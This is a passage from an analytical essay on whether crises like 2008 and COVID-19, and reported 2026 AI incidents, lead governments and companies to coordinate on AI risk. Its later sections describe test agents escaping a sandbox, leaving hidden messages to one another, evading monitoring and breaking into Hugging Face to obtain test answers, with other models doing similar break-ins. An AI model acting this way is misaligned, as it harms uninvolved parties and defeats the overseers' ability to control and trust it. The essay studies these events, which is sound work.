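This account of 2008 is too simple, because the crisis hit countries unevenly and governments disagreed about its cause. Truman notes that 14 of 24 advanced countries in one study had banking crises in 2008–10, compared with only two of 47 emerging economies. At the G7 meeting on October 10, several European officials were still blaming the United States, and Truman finds no consensus on the cause even in the G20 leaders' statement five weeks later. But governments did agree that banks needed dollars and capital immediately. This is somewhat encouraging for AI, because governments might agree to shut down a dangerous system while still arguing about why it became dangerous.

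Chatham House wants governments to draft treaties now and keep them ready, with a fixed core and separate parts that negotiators can adapt to the crisis. Governments would also agree on "red lines", such as unacceptable levels of AI risk, and on how to respond if one is crossed. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would get a formal role in emergencies. Governments would decide in advance what triggers their emergency powers, which would let them demand data from companies and temporarily restrict their systems, subject to the courts. Developers would build in ways to shut their models down, and officials would set up private channels to their foreign counterparts, similar to the AI incident channel that the United States and China are planning.

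The 2008 crisis most strongly supports the proposals on emergency powers and contacts. But a safety institute that can only advise would not be much like a central bank. The Federal Reserve could create the dollars that banks needed, whereas most safety institutes can test companies' models only with the companies' permission. To act as quickly as the Federal Reserve did, an institute would need the legal power to stop a training run and enough staff to know when to use it.

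A ready-made treaty might help less. Chatham House cites the Montreal Protocol amendment on HFCs, another group of gases. Negotiators had a full draft years before governments adopted it in 2016, so the draft saved time at the end but didn't make governments want to agree. Chatham House also suggests leaving enforcement, the division of costs and limits on sovereignty until later. This would make drafting easier now, but negotiators would then have to settle the hardest questions during a crisis, when they had the least time. Baruch and Gromyko disagreed over much the same questions in 1946.

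### A crisis with no aftermath

The plan assumes that people will still be able to govern after the crisis. That was a safe assumption in 2008, because finance ministries would have survived even a second Great Depression. Chatham House makes the same assumption about AI, although it includes loss of control among the crises that might create an opening. If an escaped AI can permanently overpower its developers, governments will not be able to hold a later summit to adopt the draft treaty.

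Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose the underlying risk of an AI catastrophe is 50%, and a smaller crisis comes first in 60% of the cases that would end in catastrophe. Suppose half of these smaller crises lead to lasting rules, which prevent the catastrophe 80% of the time. Waiting for a crisis then prevents 24% of catastrophes and lowers the risk to 38%. If better preparation raises the chance of lasting rules to 90%, the risk falls to about 28%. Even perfect preparation and perfect rules would leave it at 20%, because the other 40% of catastrophes happen without a smaller crisis first.

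Loss of control in particular may seldom come with such a warning, since a capable system might hide the signs of danger. Accidents and misuse are more likely to cause the kind of crisis Chatham House has in mind, but the resulting rules might address only the kind of harm that had occurred. After an AI-driven market crash, for example, governments might write rules for automated trading, as they wrote rules for banks after 2008.

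The objection is stronger against waiting for a crisis than against the preparations. A hotline, a shutdown procedure or a safety institute with legal powers could help before anything has gone badly wrong, if governments set the triggers for using them early enough. For example, governments could act when a test shows that a model can copy itself to outside computers, instead of waiting for the first deaths from such an escape. The swap lines also existed before Lehman failed, though they were far too small at first.

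Countries would still have to agree on international triggers, which brings back the deadlock that Chatham House describes. But they can prepare at home without a treaty. The United States and China could each give their own regulators the power to halt a training run. If both had that power before an emergency, their leaders would only need to agree on when to use it.

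## COVID-19 and the dispute over warning shots

In 2008 central banks already had most of the tools they needed. Governments had far less ready in early 2020, when a new coronavirus spread from China to the rest of the world within weeks. They closed schools and businesses for billions of people, and scientists produced vaccines within a year. But most governments started late, and they have done fairly little since to prevent another pandemic. People who expect humanity to unite against dangerous AI tend to cite the scale of the response, while those who doubt it cite the late start and the limited effort to prevent another pandemic.

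### A month of warning

Officials in Wuhan reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases on December 31, 2019. On January 20 the Chinese government confirmed that the virus passed between people, and three days later it sealed off Wuhan. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, declared an international emergency on January 30. Italy locked down on March 10 and Britain on March 23, two months after Wuhan.

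The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna pointed out in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) that Western countries had at least a month to stock up on protective equipment and build testing capacity, but most did neither. Some people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu" in March. American health authorities sent out faulty test kits in early February, and regulators did not let most other laboratories use their own tests until the end of the month, so the United States could hardly track its epidemic for several weeks.

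Such delays do serious harm because infections grow exponentially. If infections double every d days, a delay of t days multiplies them by 2^(t/d).

| Infections double every | After a week's delay | After four weeks' delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5 times as many | about 650 times as many |
| 4 days | 3.4 times | 128 times |
| 5 days | 2.6 times | about 50 times |

Delaying a lockdown also makes it longer. Suppose infections double every three days until a lockdown begins, and then halve every two weeks. If a government puts off this unpopular measure for a week, infections go through two and a third more doublings. Undoing them takes two and a third halvings, or about 33 more days of lockdown.

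Waiting caused somewhat fewer deaths than the table would suggest, because many people began staying at home before their governments told them to. Britain's public inquiry concluded in 2025 that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, or roughly half, compared with the 60% to 80% reduction the table would suggest.

Governments that waited for visible harm were also relying on old information. If one infected person in a hundred dies, about three weeks after catching the virus, then there were probably about 100 infections three weeks before the first death. If infections double every three days, there would be about 12,800 by the day of that death. An investigation of AI progress that takes 11 weeks, as METR's did, will similarly be out of date when it ends if progress speeds up in the meantime.

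### Where the response succeeded

By early April 2020, governments had told roughly half of the world's people to stay at home. Few people had expected democracies to do this. The world economy shrank by about 3% that year. Vaccine development went even better. Britain approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 2, 2020, 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps. Researchers at Imperial College London later estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14 to 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

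Countries were much worse at helping each other. By late April 2020, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of masks, medicines or other supplies, according to the World Trade Organization. Germany and France held back masks from their European partners while Italian hospitals were running short. COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half of that, partly because India, home of its main supplier, halted exports during its own outbreak. At the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

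A country that locks down or buys vaccines mostly protects its own people, much as the United States did by cutting CFCs, while one that exports masks during a shortage protects other people and leaves fewer for its own. The pandemic is therefore good evidence that governments will make enormous sacrifices to fight a danger already killing their citizens. It is much weaker evidence that they will make sacrifices for other countries or act before the deaths begin, and a pause in AI development would probably require both.

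The race among companies to develop COVID-19 vaccines did a great deal of good. Western regulators required large trials, so a company couldn't win by skipping them, and a successful vaccine also helped people in countries whose own companies had lost. By contrast, an AI developer can win by cutting back on safety, at least in the models described earlier, and everyone shares the danger if it does.

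### Krakovna's comparison with a slow takeoff

Krakovna compared the pandemic with a slow AI takeoff, which should give people experience with weaker systems, visible warning signs and time to agree that they face a serious problem. She argued that the pandemic offered all of these advantages and that most of the world's institutions wasted them.

Governments had dealt with SARS, a related virus, in 2003. The new virus also spread from people without symptoms, so some lessons from SARS did not apply well. General AI might differ from weaker AI in ways that matter just as much. Experts had warned of a coronavirus outbreak for years, yet most governments had not bought even cheap supplies. Consensus formed so slowly that anyone who wanted to act in time had to act without it and risk seeming to overreact. Krakovna concluded that unless institutions improve, a slow takeoff might not be much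 safer than a fast one.

That conclusion seems too strong. Many governments took drastic action less than three months after the first reports. This was too slow for a virus that doubled every few days, but it would be quick in a takeoff lasting several years. If the forecasts of November 2026 are right and people have about a year, three months would be a quarter of that time.

In a later update, Krakovna found that governments had generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice. She thought they might also improve after accidents with narrow AI systems. But Britain delayed its response to the earlier Alpha variant because ministers didn't want to "cancel Christmas", although they knew by then that early lockdowns work much better than late ones.

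### What governments did afterwards

In May 2025 the WHO's member countries adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as the world's first and as legally binding. It can't take effect yet because they haven't finished one of its annexes. Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences in return for access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

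*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that negotiators have disagreed about the terms since July 2025. African countries want benefit sharing to carry as much weight as access to pathogens. They have proposed that countries or regions keep control of their samples and data, and that manufacturers sign a benefit-sharing contract before using either. Some negotiators think manufacturers may get the genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan's delegate replied that countries will share quickly and confidently "when they can see what comes back".

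Poorer countries have reason to ask for guarantees. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant, and dozens of governments responded by banning flights from southern Africa. As Krakovna notes, Britain and Canada did so when the variant was already spreading within their borders. South Africa suffered for sharing information that helped everyone else. An AI company considering whether to report a dangerous incident may fear similar treatment.

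The talks have moved slowly. In June 2026 the WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) appealed for help completing the annex. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that September's round ended without consensus and that a few delegations said the stakes were too high to rush. After another round in November, members restated their aim of finishing by May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). That date is more than seven years after the WHO first called COVID-19 a pandemic.

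Governments were also slow to restrict gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Nobody has established whether COVID-19 came from an infected animal or a laboratory accident. Either way, the pandemic showed how much damage a virus from a laboratory could do.

The United States introduced a new policy in July 2026, as CIDRAP reported in *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) described its contents in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The policy bars federal funding for seven kinds of research, including work that makes pathogens spread more easily or helps them evade the immune system. It also bars funding for reviving extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus. An independent board will review risky projects, and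 researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Controlling privately funded research would require a new law.

Even some scientists who favor tighter regulation think the policy's wording is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for stricter oversight, said the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. About half of the 40 projects the government had suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The United States took six years to restrict this research. The restrictions covered only federally funded work and may have affected a good deal of harmless research.

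Officials' fear that AI could help people carry out biological attacks is leading the Trump administration to revive biosecurity programs years after cutting them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*.

### Soares's argument and the replies

Nate Soares had been watching for a response of this kind since early 2021. He had advised people worried about AI to work on pandemic policy first, as a practice run. By October 2022, when he published *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, he thought governments had failed the test because they were still paying for research that could cause a pandemic and providing little serious funding to prevent one.

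Soares considered banning gain-of-function research an easy test for governments. The pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Governments funded much of the risky research, and hardly anyone stood to make money from it. He thought the main force behind it was "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful". AI has enormous economic forces behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. If governments could not ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic, he argued, an AI incident would not get them to coordinate on something much harder.

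He considered two reasons for hope. The first was that AI safety might need only modest or imprecise help from governments, but he said he didn't really understand this view. The second was that sensible advisers might have become more senior by the time of an AI crisis. He had some sympathy for that idea but doubted that advisers have much influence, and he wanted to know why anyone expected them to be so much more effective in 2041 than they had been in 2021.

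Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of "AI 2027", replied that COVID-19 is only one example. He argued that a government can be good at one task and bad at an easier one, so he still saw perhaps a 10% chance of sane behavior on AI. He tentatively offered the Y2K repairs and the ban on biological weapons as examples of stronger responses. Other readers added the bans on CFCs and chemical weapons, and the slow spread of nuclear weapons. One of them, Mau, argued that nuclear non-proliferation must have been harder than banning gain-of-function research, because countries have much stronger reasons to want a bomb.

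These examples support Kokotajlo's point more than they support optimism about coordinating on AI. Kaj Sotala recalled the philosopher Anders Sandberg concluding that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". Chemical weapons are of little use against a well-equipped army, and CFCs had good substitutes. Non-proliferation fits this rule less well, but another reader, LawrenceC, pointed out that the superpowers wanted it and could put pressure on smaller countries. He thought AI would be harder than any of these because it is so useful and profitable.

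One failure should change someone's mind more if the test was easy. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that governments ignore such warnings 50% of the time and that they ignore them 90% of the time. One ignored warning lowers the probability of the more hopeful view from 50% to 36%. But if the warning was so clear that the hopeful view gave governments only a 10% chance of ignoring it, while the other view still gave them a 90% chance, the same failure lowers the probability of the hopeful view to 10%.

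Soares's argument depends on the second case, and COVID-19 was probably a harder test than he suggests. Fabian Schimpf, another reader, noted that officials who believed the virus came from an animal may not have seen the pandemic as a warning about laboratories. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Soares, answered that governments were also neglecting vaccine research, which protects against natural viruses too. This is a good reply, and the unfinished Pandemic Agreement supports it. The American policy of 2026 makes the failure less complete, but a response that takes six years would come too late to help in most forecasts of an AI takeoff.

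Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected on different grounds. He thought Soares was wrong to assume that warning shots matter mainly because of their effect on governments. A clear incident could also lead more people to work on AI safety and help safety researchers persuade companies to adopt particular methods. Evan Hubinger had also placed his main hope in companies that already took the risk seriously, though he was unsure that warning shots would happen at all. Relying on companies avoids the comparison with COVID-19, but competition again becomes a problem, because a company frightened by an incident may still fear losing to one that isn't.

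Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who also went on to co-write "AI 2027", replied with estimates of how likely a warning shot was to prevent catastrophe. Larsen gave less than a 10% chance that one would happen, an 80% chance that it would make developers more careful and put more resources into safety, and a 70% chance that this would be enough, for a total of less than 6%. Lifland put the chance of a warning shot at 75%, but gave only a 50% chance that the safety community would have a good plan, 35% that it could get the plan adopted, and 5% that the plan would then change the outcome, for a total of 0.66%. Both wrote quickly and said their numbers were rough, but neither expected a warning shot to be the main reason catastrophe was avoided.

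### If people had a company to blame

COVID-19 may be the wrong precedent for an AI disaster, because nobody could clearly blame a company for it. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (lc, 2022) instead uses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. No deaths were conclusively linked to it, yet by lc's account it led to so much regulation that new American reactors became uneconomical. lc argues that when people die of a disease, there are "only boring institutional failures" to blame, but that if the public could blame a large AI company for millions of deaths, politicians would compete to punish it and AI research would nearly shut down.

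The point about public anger is strong, but the nuclear case is more complicated than lc suggests. American utilities had already cut their orders for new reactors sharply before the accident, partly because of rising costs. The response was also limited to the United States, and France kept building reactors. That did not matter much to Americans, since a French accident was unlikely to hurt them, whereas an AI that escaped in another country could. One commenter added that the rules restricted civilian power and left the military's nuclear programs largely alone. A similar response to AI might restrict commercial products while secret government projects continued.

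Blame may also be hard to assign. Another commenter imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city, with experts disagreeing about whether the cause was an AI, human hackers, terrorists or an accident. In this scenario, the public would have lost interest by the time the evidence pointed to AI. lc also doubted that a disaster of this size would leave people in charge, because an AI capable of causing one could probably take control from them.

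In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (November 2023), Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued that people would act without such a disaster. He criticized what he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" in many stories about AI risk. In one of these stories, an AI-designed virus kills about 1,000 people and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Stefan Schubert, who had coined the term sleepwalk bias, found this implausible. He argued that people understand oil spills and don't expect each one to lead to worse, but would be much more frightened by a disaster from a poorly understood technology that is growing more powerful every year.

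Barnett could point to action taken before AI had done much harm. In 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain held an international summit, and leading scientists signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. He expected regulation to grow stricter as AI improved, and gave a 60% to 90% chance that by 2035 the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models.

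President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so early attention did not guarantee lasting rules. Barnett's forecast also assumes that capabilities rise noticeably over years, giving regulators time to study each generation. If the world's best AI researchers are machines by 2027, a law passed in 2034 would make his forecast correct but come far too late. He worried less that governments would fail to regulate AI than that they would do it hastily and badly.

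### What makes a warning shot work

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists conditions that make these disagreements easier to sort out. An event has to be likely enough to happen at all, and timely, meaning early enough for people to prevent something worse. It should be visceral, so that it makes an impression, and sudden, so that people don't gradually get used to it. It has to be unexpected enough to change minds. People also need to attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development, which the essay calls backlash. Somebody should also have a workable policy ready.

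The essay applies these conditions to possible AI disasters. The table shows how they apply to COVID-19 as a warning about pandemics in general and as a warning about dangerous laboratory work.

| Condition | Warning about pandemics | Warning about risky virus research |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes, it happened | Unclear, since the virus may not have come from a laboratory |
| Timely | Yes, a worse pandemic is possible | Yes |
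| Visceral | Yes | Partly, since people saw the deaths but no accident |
| Sudden | Yes | No, suspicion grew over months and years |
| Unexpected | Yes for most people, no for experts | Yes for most people, no for experts |
| Attribution | Yes | No, the origin is still in dispute |
| Backlash | Mixed, since much of the anger turned on lockdowns and vaccine mandates | Mixed, and caught up in party politics |
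| Policy ready | Yes, such as stockpiles and wastewater monitoring | Yes, the United States had paused some funding in 2014 |

The pandemic largely met the conditions that make an event frightening. It fell furthest short on attribution and backlash, which determine how people act on their fear. A deadlier virus of equally uncertain origin might have produced more fear without better policy. In that respect, lc is right that COVID-19 is weak evidence about a disaster with an obvious culprit.

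A pandemic created with AI's help could have the same weakness. Investigators might not be able to tell that AI was involved, and the company with the relevant records might have deleted them or prefer to keep quiet. A pandemic could also leave governments with little attention for AI while developers carried on working.

The list is plausible, but nobody has tested whether events that meet more of its conditions lead to better policy. The ozone hole met few of them when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. It had grown over several years above Antarctica, where almost nobody lives, and scientists had not yet agreed on its cause. The hole may still have helped, because governments were already negotiating a treaty and the industry could accept it.

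### When a shock makes things worse

An AI disaster might also speed up the race to build advanced AI. Bensinger, commenting on lc's post, thought it entirely plausible that a warning shot would either delay advanced AI or bring it closer. A disaster could convince governments that AI is powerful and that they need more of it. New rules might bind the most careful developers and leave reckless ones elsewhere free to catch up. Frightened officials also make worse decisions in a hurry, and bad rules can be hard to remove.

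The atomic bomb is the clearest precedent. A commenter on Soares's post observed that Western governments responded to physicists' warnings by hurrying to build it. Some readers were reassured that the US government treats AI as a national security issue, since it might then take the danger more seriously than it took COVID-19. Another replied that officials might then risk losing control of AI in order to stay ahead of China.

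*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes how AI companies could turn a disaster to their advantage. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and ask for freedom to build a better AI for defense. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, companies could say the model had been too stupid to notice and that the solution was a smarter one. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that this may be too cynical, but they expect any disaster that leaves people able to respond to come from a fairly weak AI, so the response may have nothing to do with superintelligence.

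Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an opening. They think politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban the development of superintelligence, if enough people in government already wanted a ban and were ready to act. Officials who already wanted to race ahead could use the same disaster to get more money for AI.

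## The AI incidents of 2026 and the response in the United States

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Nobody died and the damage was modest, but OpenAI had neither wanted nor noticed the break-in, and AI companies, the public and the American government had to decide how to react. Their reactions are the first direct test of the coordination argument on AI. Until then, people who argued about warning shots had to reason from pandemics and nuclear reactors.

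### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. On July 16, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure over a weekend. The company did not know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its own models had carried out the attack.

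OpenAI had been measuring how well several models could attack software. It had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability, and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The test had 898 exercises, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Copies of the models got stuck on these, found previously unknown flaws in the sandbox, reached the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might be storing the answers, and broke in to get them.

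OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the copies, or agents, worked together. OpenAI had intended them to work alone, but they left one another messages, divided up the work and sometimes called themselves a "swarm". One agent held back because the attack looked unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part. Most already had the answers they were looking for but carried on because they misjudged how OpenAI would grade the test, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

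| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | OpenAI's security team starts work on an outage and later clears the messages without realising their importance |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
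| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI went public quickly, two days after its own alert, but this was ten weeks after the first message. The agents had put their plans in writing, but OpenAI's monitors did not cover these tests. The company concluded that the system it was using by late August would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

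*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls the incident the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish on their own. Everyone knew the cause within days, a condition that COVID-19 didn't meet as a warning about laboratories. That depended on OpenAI's willingness to admit its role. Federal law didn't require the company to report the incident, and Covino and colleagues think the harm was probably too small to trigger state reporting requirements.

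Incidents at other companies soon came to light. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and a fourth case had emerged by September 9. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake had given the models internet access. The models discounted evidence that their targets were real. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported similar cases in August and September. Because four of the leading developers were affected, the incidents were hard to blame on one careless company.

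### What the companies stopped, and for how long

OpenAI immediately stopped running its strongest models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out these steps on August 18. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold on that date and on August 26, when it published its full account.

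The company extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, a rule the committee in "AI 2027" did not have.

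OpenAI wrote the rule for itself and can drop it. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Outside checks help somewhat. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, investigated the July incident and published their own report. In October, METR reported several ways an agent could have avoided the monitoring OpenAI had in July.

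On August 7 OpenAI also delayed its next model, Astra, because early tests suggested that its hacking ability might be "Critical", the highest level in the company's safety policy. Astra had played no part in the break-in and the delay came from an existing policy, so OpenAI might well have delayed the model even if the break-in had not happened. Axios wrote that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

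These pauses complicate the companies' claim that none of them can slow down alone. OpenAI slowed down alone for at least a few weeks, at what it called great cost. However, the agents had also taken control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and even a purely self-interested company would have wanted to fix that before continuing. The pause shows that a developer will stop to repair its own security, but it is much weaker evidence that one would stop for months because of a danger that falls mostly on other people.

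In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that companies should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard. The same article lists four people who had recently left senior ethics, safety and alignment roles at OpenAI. By September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed the work they had slowed, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later.

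### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published the petition "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories write that the world doesn't have these tools yet, so they agree that one of the five premises, that humanity has means that work, is not yet true.

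The petition had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a saved copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). A week later it had more than 1,300. The signatories included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (thezvi) reproduces a count from the first evening, with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

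| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These shares are small, but senior people were much more likely to sign, and not signing doesn't mean someone disagreed. Elon Musk's xAI was the only conspicuous absence.

The petition doesn't ask any company to slow down now. It gives no date or test result that should trigger a slowdown, and it doesn't mention extinction. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They want the option to pause later, with a third party checking that everyone complies.

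Nate Soares thought this far too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. He also objected that "emerging risks" could mean today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity, depending on the reader. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but defended it on the grounds that a blunter text would have won fewer signatures. Daniel Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance that people would choose a safer path, but said his numbers were only guesses.

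The petition was probably in preparation before July 21, so the break-in more likely added signatures and press attention than prompted it. Anthropic had called for a pause mechanism on June 4, OpenAI had helped with the petition's wording, and the text collected over a thousand signatures in one day. The signatories were most worried about the automation of AI research, which had been speeding up for months.

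### The September posts

The largest burst of public alarm came on September 8, seven weeks after the disclosure, when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger backed him. Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, said both companies were more concerned with beating each other and foreign competitors than with safety, according to Huamani (2026), *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

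Some readers suspected a marketing stunt. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

Hubinger's post was more unusual because he still worked at Anthropic. He wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, added that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years. The writer Cal Newport responded angrily, under a headline accusing the company of threatening to kill billions of people.

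His reaction points to a difficulty for the coordination argument. When the people building AI warn that it is dangerous, the public can respond by wanting to stop them or by no longer believing them. An Anthropic employee who says that AI may kill everyone and goes back to work the next morning can prompt both responses.

The day after the posts, Paul Christiano, who had argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, Axios reported. Such appointments take longer than a day to arrange, so the posts can't have caused this one, though the summer's incidents may have contributed.

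### What Washington had started before July

The American government had begun to act on powerful AI in the spring. On April 7 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had survived in widely used software for nearly two decades. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, traces the federal review process to that announcement.

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI on May 21 but cancelled because he disliked the text, according to PBS. He said the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". On June 2 he signed an order under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to new models before release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the order explicitly disclaims any mandatory licensing or approval requirement.

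Ten days later the Commerce Department took a far more forceful step, using its export control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for all customers, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that an American official confirmed the department's letter. Commerce withdrew the restriction on June 30, after 18 days, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026). Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

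As in 2008, the government moved fastest where it already had a legal tool. It was able to take a leading model off the market in a day, without a new law and before any AI had broken into an outside company. But it used that power to keep the technology from foreigners. Anthropic could still train stronger models, and an export rule does nothing about a model that escapes from a test in its developer's own laboratory, as OpenAI's did about a week after the restriction ended.

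### What Washington did after July

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, was following the incident and members of Congress had introduced new bills, according to a report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a "kill switch" law. Another proposal would require auditors accredited by the Commerce Department.

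Forlini's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House went over its review framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4 and refused to publish it. The June order had required such a framework before the incident, and the incident apparently changed it little. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) found in September that the framework set no public standard for reporting incidents, seven weeks after an incident that the government had learned about through a voluntary disclosure. The European Union already requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

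Congress debated AI legislation at length but passed none. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the week after Coxon's post, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described this as an unusual moment of agreement. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published the same day, was less hopeful, with Trump still opposed to regulation. Two weeks later, the bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

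Some of the delay was tactical. Many senior Democrats said privately that they would gain little by offering a bill on frontier AI before the next Congress, when they expected to control the House, according to another article on the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Waiting was a reasonable way to get a stronger law, but it would take longer. Some of the people who most wanted to act therefore had a reason to wait, whereas the coordination argument usually assumes that delay comes from ignorance or rivalry.

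By early September, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. He later declared a "national emergency" over AI, though a senator's declaration has no legal force, and also called for a pause on advanced models.

Regulators did more with powers they already had. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The inquiry had begun in the summer, and the FTC reportedly sought records of safety incidents, among other documents, so the break-ins were probably one of the causes.

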